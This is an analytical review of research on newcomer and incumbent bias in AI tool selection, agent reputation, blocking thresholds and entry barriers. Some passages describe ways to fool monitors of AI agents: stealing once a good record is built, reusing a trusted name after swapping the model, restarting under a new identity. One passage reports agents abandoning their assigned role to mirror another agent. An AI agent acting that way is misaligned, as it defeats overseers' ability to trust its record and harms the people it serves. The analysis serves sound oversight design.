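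Familiar names mattered less in a newer experiment. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, offered five models sets of tools whose listings differed in only one part, such as the name or the input fields. For these two parts, they compared a form common among existing tools with a rarer one. The common form of the name made a statistically clear difference in only 6 of 29 estimates.

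Common input fields helped more often, but this seems to be due more to what the field names mean than to how familiar they are. Renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of two-way choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%. An ID may not be an email address, so the models had some reason to avoid the tool with "recipient_id". When a request required sending a copy to someone and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time. The experiment used generic names, so it doesn't test whether models favour famous providers.

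Familiarity can be a legitimate reason for a model to choose a code library. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues' argument that coding models tend to use widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular equivalents. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries models recommended had a median age of more than seven years. But *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that a model can write much better code with one library than with another that does a similar job. If a model has seen few examples of a new library, avoiding it may spare the user some bugs, even if the library is just as good.

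### How much are reviews worth?

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock online shop where an AI agent sees eight products and buys one. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories and randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

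All three models tested preferred products with more reviews, but to different degrees. The middle row of the table is the paper's own calculation, and the other two rows are derived from its estimates.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase after reviews double, starting from 10% | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price increase that cancels out a doubling of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
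| Rating lead that a product with 50 reviews needs against one with 5,000 | 0.39 stars | 0.41 stars | 0.43 stars |

A cautious shopper has a reason to discount a rating based on 50 reviews, but probably not by 0.4 stars. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 stars below the average for 50 reviews and 0.03 below it for 5,000. A shopper who compared lower bounds would only need the newcomer's average to be 0.25 stars higher.

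The models also gave established products credit for extra reviews that add almost no precision. Going from 5,000 reviews to 10,000 raises the lower bound by less than 0.01 stars, but the ACES estimates imply that it is worth about 0.06 stars to each model. The models may have treated popularity as a sign of quality in itself, which is sometimes reasonable. The formula assumes that every doubling counts equally, and a hundredfold gap in reviews is probably well beyond the changes the researchers tested.

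### Praise in place of a record

A new product or tool can also make up for a missing track record with unchecked claims. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two OpenAI models pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect. Combining four kinds of praise in a listing made the models about 43 percentage points more likely to choose that tool, an effect as large as or larger than that of a verifiable specification. The praise sometimes led the models to choose tools whose limits were too small for the job.

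Chu and Hou tested a stronger version with the skincare brands, giving some of the invented ones a made-up clinical trial and an endorsement by dermatologists without changing any other specification. When one of the nine invented brands had such a claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine had one, the claims no longer distinguished them, and the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%.

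The invented brands without a claim did worst. When only some of their rivals had a claim, they received none of the 1,414 recommendations. The models trusted unproven brands that fabricated evidence too much, but this didn't help the unproven brands that made no such claims.

### News outlets, journals and sellers

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. It ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. The larger models had strong preferences and tended to agree with one another, while the smallest had weak ones.

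Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose papers labelled with the medical journal *NEJM* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision.

More data about a source did not reliably mean more trust. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The content of the text about an outlet may matter more than the amount.

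A comparison of two names for the same source is closer to a test of data-richness bias. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model may not have linked the handle to the organisation, though it may also have rated the handle lower because it belongs to a social media account.

Khan and colleagues then gave the models three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them pick one. Most of the larger models changed their picks when the researchers swapped the outlet labels. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist content.

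Prompts worked better when they gave the model a goal. In a test with Amazon sellers, most of them little known, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. It chose the fastest seller 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when told to prioritise speed. Even without guidance, the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's algorithm for picking a default seller did. That algorithm heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships, so an AI agent that replaced it could treat small sellers better.

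### Do the results apply to current agents?

Developers have since released successors to most of these models, and even a minor update can change the figures. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially from some products to others. Its preference also switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. Figures such as the 0.075-star threshold and the 37% price premium therefore describe specific model versions.

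The preference for known brands has lasted better. In Monaco and colleagues' page experiment, published in November 2026, all four models ranked the page higher under its real brand. The researchers also put 80 shopping questions to three AI search engines and found that brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Those brands may have appeared more often partly because their products were better, since the researchers did not control for quality.

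Web search didn't weaken the link between popularity and mentions, perhaps because the models sometimes start by searching for names they already know. Of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned in response to travel questions, its first round of searches had included 45% of the most popular, compared with 7% of the least popular. Adding a short description of the buyer weakened the link somewhat, much as a stated goal changed the choice of Amazon sellers.

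A different kind of search can remove the incumbent's advantage. In a small test, Chu and Hou added a step that passed the models only the five products whose descriptions best matched the request. When no brand made special claims, the real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. A newcomer's chances therefore depend on both the model and how the developer builds the search step.

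The preference for whichever option comes first has also persisted. In tests Li, Qiao and Gao ran in August and September 2026, all five models picked the first of two tools for placing an order at least 92% of the time when the tools differed only in name. But the researchers had turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many working agents use.

All of these experiments also end after a single choice, while a working agent can try an unfamiliar tool, check the result and remember it for the next task. An initial preference for known names would matter less for such an agent, as long as it tried the unfamiliar tool at least once.

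## When does a newcomer deserve less trust?

Much of the distrust described so far comes from a lack of information. Another argument for distrusting newcomers holds even if nearly all of them are honest. When new names are freely available, anyone who cheats can drop the old name and come back as a newcomer, so welcoming newcomers to a market also means welcoming cheats who have returned.

### Why newcomers pay dues

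*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this argument with a repeated game. In each round, a large population splits into random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. The table shows the points a player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. After each round some players leave for good and an equal number arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

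If players can't change their names, they can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. When they can change names freely, a cheater can escape this punishment by taking a new one. Threatening to end all cooperation forever after a single act of cheating would work without hurting newcomers, but only if nobody ever made a mistake. Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally do, as when a lost connection looks like quitting a losing game. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so this threat would soon end cooperation for everyone.

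Friedman and Resnick's alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. Ignoring mistakes, veterans cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings under Friedman and Resnick's formula. A newcomer then averages about −0.05 points in the first round, while a veteran averages about 1.06. A veteran who cheats out of turn gains one point, but has a 90% chance of still being in the game for the next round, and starting that round as a newcomer means averaging 1.11 points less. The expected loss is therefore about one point, the same as the gain, so if veterans cheated newcomers any less often, cheating out of turn would be worthwhile.

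Dues cost the population something. If *α* is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

which is 0.947 in this example, compared with 1 if everybody always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can profit by abandoning alone) does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. Veterans have to expect enough more than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and return. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take from newcomers, because the newcomer's loss of two points is partly the veteran's gain of one. Starting newcomers on low-stakes exchanges is less efficient in this model, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. Waiving the dues after a round without cheating barely helps either, since such rounds almost never happen in a large population.

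The newcomers in this game are as good as the veterans and are treated worse only because their names have no history. This fits the definition of data-richness bias, but players who stopped doing it would lose more than they gained. However, the argument justifies only enough distrust to cancel the gain from cheating, and in the example one round of distrust is enough. It also depends on cheats being able to get new names. A company that issues its own agents' identities can prevent that, so the argument gives it little reason to hold up a new agent's request to open the payroll database.

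### Paying for a name

An entry fee can replace dues. Players can trust from the start any newcomer who has paid it, because a cheat would have to pay again to rejoin. But a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee would have to exceed 110 points to stop a rich player from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in the whole game.

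Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other players then know that the holder can't return under a second certified name, but not who the holder is. They can trust certified newcomers and be wary of everyone else. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the person or company operating the agent, since one operator can create thousands of agents.

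Permanent names work in this game partly because everyone can see the full history of play. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that in large groups with a few players who never cooperate, making identities observable does little to support cooperation, but letting partners communicate helps much more.

### When a good record makes cheating pay

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players gain the same amount from cheating however long they have been around. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an agent with a better record can steal more. The model describes a reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both attract business. An honest agent earns a fee on that business, while a dishonest one takes a large part of the money it handles and starts again with almost no reputation. An agent cheats if what it can take now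 exceeds the value of its record plus the cost of restarting.

The table applies the paper's baseline figures to two invented agents. Each earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money it handles. Restarting costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business a month. A dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and reputations change slowly enough to ignore.

| | Agent handling $300 a month | Agent handling $1,000 a month |
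|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | $180 | $600 |
| Money it could steal | $210 | $700 |
| Cost of restarting | −$50 | −$50 |
| Value of later fees under the new name | $5 | $5 |
| Value of cheating | $165 | $655 |

The smaller agent stays honest and the larger one cheats. More business makes cheating more tempting whenever the share an agent can steal exceeds *f*/(1 − *β*), where *f* is the fee and *β* is the value today of a dollar next month. In this example, the limit is 60%. If a dollar next month were worth 95 cents today, the limit would be 120%, and an agent with more business would have more reason to stay honest. When reputations change faster, the temptation to cheat can rise with the amount of business over some ranges and fall over others.

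A monitor that relaxes as an agent's record grows may therefore do so just as cheating becomes profitable. The model has not been fitted to data on real agents, and it assumes that whoever controls the agent cares only about profit. Still, it suggests that an overseer should consider both how much an agent can take and how long it has behaved well.

Losing a good record is a real punishment in this model. When Gatta and colleagues simulated cheats that kept their old name and part of their reputation, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations than when cheats had to start again.

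#### What a stake changes

A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if it cheats. Suppose the larger agent has to deposit $200, or 20% of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs it $6 a month. Cheating is now worth about $455 and staying honest $540, so the agent stays honest.

But the deposit also makes honest work less profitable. The agent keeps $54 of each $60 in fees, so it gains less from doing better work to attract more customers. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for an agent that always stays honest, a larger stake never increases the best level of effort and can reduce it. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. In the same analysis, an agent tends to put in more effort when its record is more mature, because a better rating is then more valuable. It tends to put in less when its rating is already high, because it has less to gain from improving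 it.

Stakes can also exclude newcomers who have no money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI agents start without assets and proposes letting them pledge their reputation as collateral. But a newcomer has no reputation to pledge either. A deposit proportional to the business handled, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, is easier on newcomers than a fixed fee. The new identity in the example would need to deposit only $2.

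### How often are newcomers harmful?

Newcomers may also deserve less trust because a larger share of them are harmful. The best figures are for web domains (the names in web addresses), which criminals buy cheaply and abandon quickly.

Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) examined the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top. By May 18, 2026, security companies had put 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists. Interisle, a consulting firm, attributes about 98% of these to people who registered the domain for a malicious purpose, and the rest to attackers who took over someone else's domain.

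*Newly Registered Domains*, an older analysis published in August 2019 by Unit 42, a security company's research team, used the company's web filter. The two sources' rates differ widely depending on what each counts.

| New domains | Share counted as harmful | What counted as harm |
|---|---|---|
| All generic endings, 2025 (Interisle) | 10% | A blocklist entry by May 18, 2026 |
| The same domains, projected | 20% | Also expected later entries, and related domains that the lists missed |
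| .com only, 2025 | 4.9% | A blocklist entry by April 30, 2026, and signs of malicious registration |
| .top only, 2025 | 34.6% | The same |
| New domains, 2019 (Unit 42) | 1.27% | Malware, phishing or control of infected computers |
| The same domains, broader count | Over 70% | Also parked, questionable, nearly empty, adult and gambling sites, among others |

Unit 42's broader count is a poor measure of harm because it includes sites classed as suspicious for "insufficient content", and a new site often has little content because its owner is still building it. Blocklists have a similar problem. According to Interisle, some of their scoring systems rate young domains as less trustworthy, so age may help put a domain on the list that researchers then use to show that young domains are dangerous. Some criminals respond by leaving their domains unused for months, which makes age a less reliable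 sign that a domain is legitimate.

Neither source shows how much more dangerous a new domain is than an old one. Unit 42's filter classed 0.07% of the 10,000 most popular sites as malicious, and the rate for new domains was about 18 times as high. But the popular sites were also mostly established, and an obscure old site might be riskier than a popular one. Interisle doesn't compare its 10% with a rate for older domains.

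Another common mistake is to conclude that most new domains are malicious because most malicious domains are new. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* reports that attackers created most of the malicious domains in a 2026 study and used them within weeks, but most new domains could still be harmless. The study also included only domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal during the five months it covered, which favours new ones.

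Other facts about a domain can be more informative than its age. The rate for .top is seven times the rate for .com, and at one registrar (a company that sells domains) 88% of new registrations were later blocklisted. Price matters too, which fits the argument about cheap names. Interisle cites research that links each one-dollar price cut to 49% more malicious registrations, and automated registration to a 401% increase. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, an article by the head of an internet industry coalition, adds that the research project *INFERMAL* (2025) found discounts more strongly associated with abuse than the base price.

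Comparable figures for new user accounts and AI agents are harder to find. Xiong and colleagues found widespread signs of fake reviewers on ERC-8004, but that finding doesn't show how often new agents cause harm. A company that used the 10% figure for domains to set its policy on agents would be guessing.

### When does blocking pay?

Even an accurate harm rate doesn't determine whether to block newcomers. That also depends on how much a harmful request costs and how much a harmless one is worth. If *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the loss from a harmful request and *B* the benefit of a harmless one, blocking pays when

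*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B*/(*L* + *B*)

With a loss of 1,000 and a benefit of 10, the threshold is about 1%. Suppose 2% of newcomers' requests and 0.2% of incumbents' requests are harmful, and the overseer knows nothing else about them.

| For every 10,000 requests | Newcomers | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 | 20 |
| Loss if all go through | 200,000 | 20,000 |
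| Benefit if all go through | 98,000 | 99,800 |
| Better choice | Block all | Allow all |

The overseer blocks every request from newcomers, although 98% are harmless, and allows every request from incumbents, including the 20 harmful ones. It is calibrated, but its false-positive rate is 100% for newcomers and zero for incumbents. An overseer that could only allow or block would have to accept these unequal rates or lose money.

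The result depends on the loss from a harmful request and the estimated harm rate. If the loss were 400 instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise to 2.4% and all the newcomers would pass. If the loss stayed at 1,000 but the overseer estimated a harm rate of 2% from a list that counted newness as a sign of harm, when the true rate was 0.9%, it would block newcomers that it should let through. For domains, at Interisle's rate of 10%, blocking is worthwhile if the loss from a harmful visit is more than 9 times the value of a harmless one. At Unit 42's rate of 1.27%, the loss would have to be about 78 times that value.

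More information about newcomers can change which requests an overseer should allow, even if their average harm rate stays the same. Suppose half of the newcomers' requests come from operators with a harm rate of 0.5%, and half from operators with a rate of 3.5%. The average is still 2%, but an overseer that can tell the two groups apart should allow the first group's requests. On those 5,000 requests it would gain 49,750 and lose 25,000. Blocking all newcomers is therefore hard to defend when the overseer could check something more informative than age. The figures for .com and .top suggest that it often can.

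The harm from a wrong decision also depends on what the overseer does. The CircleID article argues that an email filter can block a domain on moderate suspicion because it can quickly correct a mistake. Suspending the domain takes down every website and mailbox that uses it, so it requires stronger evidence. Similarly, a company needs less evidence to delay an agent's request for a minute than to ban the agent. Delay is also closer than blocking to Friedman and Resnick's dues, because their newcomers become veterans after one round, while a newcomer whose every request is blocked never builds a record.

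### The same name, a different agent

All of these arguments assume that past behavior under a name helps predict future behavior under it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this assumption often fails for AI agents. An agent consists of a language model, a prompt of instructions, tools, stored memory and the software that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these while the name and ratings stay the same.

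They describe three ways to exploit this:

- An operator earns a good reputation with one model or prompt, then switches to another under the same name.
- An operator abandons an agent with a bad reputation and starts an identical one under a new name.
- Someone copies a trusted agent's behaviour, modifies the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its parts stay the same. *Echoing*, by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, studied more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents and found cases where an agent abandoned its assigned role and began to mirror the other agent. For example, a buyer's agent might start to act like the seller while still using the buyer's name.

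Hu and colleagues also doubt that a bad rating can discipline an agent. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it is in use, and an operator can erase its memory. They accept that for today's services with identifiable operators, a bad rating loses the operator business and so gives it a reason to fix the agent. But they expect this incentive to fail as agents delegate to other agents and some run without any owner. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents.

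That claim is too strong for agents whose operators have something to lose. Hu and colleagues write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when players can freely change names, but most cooperation survives in the dues-paying game. A record can also remain informative if the operator seldom changes the agent, or if the overseer can see when the operator changes it.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about what a record measures. Suppose a company replaced the model in its year-old finance agent last night, and this morning started a new agent with the model, prompt and tools that the old one had used all year. The new agent's name has no history, but most of the year's evidence describes it better than it describes the old agent. A monitor that tracks history by name would trust the wrong agent. The length of a record is therefore a weaker reason to trust or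 distrust an agent than it seems. A short record is still a reason to distrust a newcomer from an unknown operator, because a dishonest operator can bring back an exact copy of its old agent under a new name.

Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They leave open how large a change must be to count. If every change reset an agent's reputation, many agents would always be newcomers. An agent that completes two tasks a day and gets a new prompt every two weeks would have at most 28 results on its record, and even a flawless agent needs 35 successes before the lower end of Wilson's interval reaches 90%.

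## Does early distrust keep newcomers out for good?

Over time, an overseer corrects more of its overestimates of newcomers than its underestimates. If it trusts a bad newcomer and gives it work, some of the work fails, and the overseer can correct its estimate. But if it distrusts a good newcomer and gives it no work, it gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. Lenders have the same selective-labels problem with applicants they refuse.

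Suppose an overseer assigns each task to one of two agents. The incumbent is known to succeed 70% of the time. The newcomer would succeed 90% of the time, but the overseer's estimate for any agent without a record is 50%. If the overseer always picks the agent with the higher estimate, it picks the incumbent every time, so the newcomer never builds a record and its estimate stays at 50%. Over 1,000 tasks, this produces about 700 successes, compared with about 900 if the newcomer had done them all.

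A trial of 20 tasks would almost certainly have exposed the error. Under a uniform prior, the newcomer's score passes 70% if it completes at least 15 of the 20 tasks, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% does that about 99% of the time. If the newcomer's true rate had been 30%, the trial would have led to about 8 fewer successes, because the newcomer would have completed about 6 of the tasks and the incumbent about 14.

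An overseer can keep good newcomers out even if its estimate of newcomers is right on average. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time, a third of newcomers succeed 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. Newcomers then average 50%, so the incumbent is the better choice for any single task. But over 1,000 tasks, a 20-task trial gains about 198 successes if the newcomer is good and loses 8 if it is bad, for an average gain of about 61. An overseer that chooses one task at a time misses this gain because it puts no value on what it could learn from the trial.

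An overseer that distrusts newcomers could delay them, keep good ones out permanently, or give incumbents market power, meaning that incumbents could charge more or do worse work without losing customers. Each of these effects needs separate evidence. A newcomer may wait a month and then succeed, and an incumbent that keeps its customers may still face enough competition to hold its prices down.

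### When do early errors correct themselves?

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model firms that hire one after another. Each firm sees candidates from two equally skilled groups and hires the one with the highest predicted skill. It predicts skill from visible characteristics, such as exam scores, using a regression on past hires. Firms fit a separate regression for each group, because the same score or reference letter may mean different things in different groups. They share their data, but they observe a worker's skill only after hiring. The firms are not prejudiced. They also don't experiment, because each hires only once and would gain nothing from what it learned.

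A few unlucky early hires can make the regression underrate a whole group. If every firm sees one candidate from each group, the error fades because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate despite the underestimate, which improves the data. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total loss, compared with always hiring the best candidate, grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so with four times as many hires, the average loss per hire falls by about half.

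The error can persist if one minority candidate faces many majority candidates, because at least one majority candidate will nearly always look good. Ten majority candidates all fall below their group's median about once in 1,000 rounds, and twenty about once in a million. For a version with a single characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that if the majority pool is larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, firms may never hire from the minority again after an initial sampling phase. The probability of this shrinks very slowly, if at all, as the number of hires grows. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* groups this result with other "learning traps", in which a society stops learning about a group it disfavours.

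By the same reasoning, a new kind of AI agent might recover from a bad start if it competed with one older agent for each job, but not if it competed with twenty. But unlike these one-time employers, a company that assigns thousands of tasks has a reason to experiment.

#### Watching for successes or for failures

A newcomer can also lose out when the overseer's beliefs are accurate and the candidates barely differ. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) study an employer with one task and two workers, A and B. Each worker is either good or bad, and A is slightly more likely to be good. The employer learns about a worker only while that worker has the task, and can choose a safe alternative if both look bad.

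The result depends on whether the employer can observe successes or failures. In some jobs, good workers occasionally produce a visible success and bad ones never do. The employer starts with A, but each day without a success lowers the employer's estimate of A until it matches the estimate of B. The employer then splits the task equally between them until one succeeds or both seem too poor to keep. In other jobs, bad workers occasionally produce a visible failure and good ones never do. Each day without a failure then raises the employer's estimate of A, so B gets a chance only if A fails.

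Suppose A has an 80% chance of being good and B 79%, and that the revealing event happens once a month on average. If the employer watches for successes, B waits less than two days, unless A succeeds first, which has a probability of about 5%. If the employer watches for failures, B's expected lifetime earnings as a share of A's are close to

(1 − *p*) × *λ*/(*λ* + *r*)

where *p* is the chance that A is good, *λ* is the rate at which a bad worker visibly fails, and *r* is the rate at which the workers discount the future. With a discount rate of 10% a year, B can expect about a fifth of what A earns. Detecting failures faster would hardly help, because B still gets no chance if A is good. A better pool of workers makes the gap wider. If each had about a 95% chance of being good, B could expect only about 5% of A's earnings.

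Bardhi and colleagues give airline pilots and prison guards as examples of jobs where failures matter most, and salespeople and athletes as examples of jobs where successes do. AI agents are in the same position as the pilots and guards when their monitors mainly log violations. If a job produces both successes and failures, the gap between near-equal workers disappears only when successes arrive faster.

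The employer loses almost nothing by excluding B, who is no better than A. But in the opening example, the excluded newcomer was the better agent, and the company lost 200 successes. An overseer can therefore shut newcomers out for a long time and still do its own job well, so exclusion alone doesn't show that it is making mistakes.

Lower pay does not solve B's problem in this model. When Bardhi and colleagues extend the model to a large market with flexible wages, workers from the disfavoured group still wait, even if they can pay employers for an early chance. A pass-fail test before hiring helps only a little, because B goes first only when B passes and A fails. In the example, that happens at most 16% of the time, even if the test is nearly perfect. A finely graded score can bring B's chance of going first close to one half.

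The gap also widens as jobs become scarcer relative to workers. This may especially hurt new AI agents. A busy human incumbent has to turn work away, but a company can often run more copies of an established agent, which leaves no overflow for a newcomer.

#### Newcomers who never enter

Distrust can also affect who enters a market. In *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, Vellodi (2026) assumes that firms pay a fixed cost to enter without knowing whether their quality is high or low. In the model, prices are fixed, each firm can serve a limited number of customers, and most customers choose firms by ratings based on reviews.

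Customers weigh a firm's rating against the chance of being served. If an established firm has a 90% chance of being good and a new one 50%, customers will try the new firm only once their chance of being served at the established one drops to about 56%. Until then, the new firm makes few sales and gets few reviews. Some potential entrants decide the wait isn't worth the cost, so customers have fewer firms to choose from.

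Among the rules that Vellodi considers, the best one for customers stops adding reviews once a firm's rating is high enough, so the firm keeps its rating and sells at full capacity. Some bad firms keep selling this way, but the prospect of a secure high rating attracts enough new firms to leave customers better off. This rule would be risky for an AI monitor because an operator can replace an established agent's language model overnight, whereas a firm's quality never changes in Vellodi's model.

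If prices can adjust, new firms can attract customers by charging less, and the best policy in the model is to publish every review. But real newcomers may not lower their prices. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few novice freelancers lower their initial wages. Its survey suggests that novices are unsure of their own abilities and expect employers to see a low wage as a sign of low quality.

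Low prices can also distort ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market where customers rate value for money, so a low-quality newcomer can charge little at first, collect good ratings, and profit from them later. Good ratings are then weaker evidence of quality, and high-quality newcomers have less reason to enter.

### Evidence that newcomers are delayed

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied US approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, from 1977 to 2007. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into product codes, and the first device in a new code spent 34% longer (7.2 months) under review than the second. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

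Unfamiliar technology doesn't seem to explain the delay. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some later designs in new codes, and the first devices in those codes still took longer to approve, although the regulator already knew the technology. Once Stern accounted for whether a device had a new code, its technological novelty did not help explain the delay.

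The lack of clear criteria seems to have mattered more. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA published formal guidance after it had approved several products. Approvals after the guidance took 6.1 months less, a drop of about 40%. A company without written criteria for a new category of AI agent might cause a similar delay, even if the agents do familiar work.

These results concern new categories of product, and an established company can be the first to enter one. They also cover only devices that the FDA eventually approved, so we can't tell from them how many pioneers gave up. The first product isn't always slower, either. Stern cites earlier research on drugs, which found that the first entrant to a market got through review about a week faster than the second.

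Some delay for testing is worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared device regulation in the United States with the less demanding system in the European Union. In their estimated model, they could not distinguish the US level of testing from the level that would maximise the combined gains of everyone in the market, and the EU could have benefited from more testing.

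Some rules delay new AI agents and other new software. SmartScreen requires a minimum record, which takes a new program weeks to build, and Cairn's default settings leave out agents with only one rating.

### Evidence that good newcomers are lost

The delay may discourage some device makers from going first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among later entrants, depending on the definition. Such firms may be unable to afford the wait, but they may also avoid new markets for other reasons.

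Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested the idea by giving randomly chosen newcomers a record. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, a website for hiring remote freelancers, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and gave those who did the work a public rating from one to five, based on measures such as speed and accuracy. Half of the hired workers were eligible only for a brief, polite comment. The other half could also get a detailed comment on their performance if they scored at least four.

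| Outcomes in the next two months | Found any other job | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Novices Pallais didn't hire | 12% | $10 |
| Novices she hired, brief comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced workers she didn't hire | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced workers she hired, brief comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced workers she hired, detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

She chose which novices to hire at random, so they were on average as able as those she didn't hire. After a single short job, about 18 more out of every 100 found work than among the novices she hadn't hired. Other employers hired these people once they had a record, but would have passed them over without one. Experienced workers did not benefit significantly from one more ordinary rating, though a detailed comment helped them.

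The gain seems to have come from the information employers received rather than from practice. The jobs lasted at most ten hours and included no training. During the jobs, other employers could see that Pallais had hired the workers but couldn't yet see a rating, and the workers were no more likely to get other jobs than those she hadn't hired. Their results improved in the week after the ratings appeared.

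More information didn't help everyone. Among workers rated four or five, a detailed comment revealing that they had missed a deadline lowered their later earnings by an average of $35, while one confirming that they had met a deadline raised them by $24.

Across all the workers Pallais hired, the average gain in total earnings grew from about $20 after two months to $66 after six. This is evidence that people who didn't get a first job were at a lasting disadvantage, though six months is too short to show that they were shut out for good. One rating was also not enough for most novices, since 70% of those who got a brief comment found no other work in the first two months.

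The hired workers could have taken jobs from others. To check, Pallais compared job categories that the experiment affected more with those it affected less. She estimates that the experiment added about 950 hours of work a week across the site. The people she had hired worked about 1,010 extra hours a week, so they displaced few others. Even on conservative assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700, although the data entry was useless. The comparison between job categories is less certain than the main result because she didn't choose the affected categories at random.

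In consumer lending, the evidence that early distrust keeps newcomers out is weaker. Blattner and Nelson estimated how often lenders mistakenly refuse creditworthy applicants, but credit-score hysteresis, in which refusals keep credit files thin, remains a hypothesis. Chard and colleagues' simulation of Cairn's hard filter shows how AI agents could be locked out, but they didn't count the honest agents that lost work.

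### Evidence that incumbents gain market power

In the oDesk experiment, average hourly pay fell by an estimated 22 cents after hundreds of workers gained a rating, mainly because of changes in data-entry work. Established workers may therefore have earned more while few rivals had a record, though some of the drop could have come from employers hiring a larger share of low-paid newcomers. Even if established workers did benefit from the shortage, no single freelancer on a site that size could set prices.

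*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides stronger evidence from medical devices. The FDA has moved some established types of device to lighter review, at times firms found hard to predict. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose review did not change.

When devices moved from the strictest level to the middle one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600%, and entry by existing device makers rose about fivefold. When devices moved from the middle level to the lightest, entry by new firms rose by 72% and entry by existing firms didn't change. The price of outpatient procedures that used these devices fell by 32%. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly after moves to the middle level and fell after moves to the lightest.

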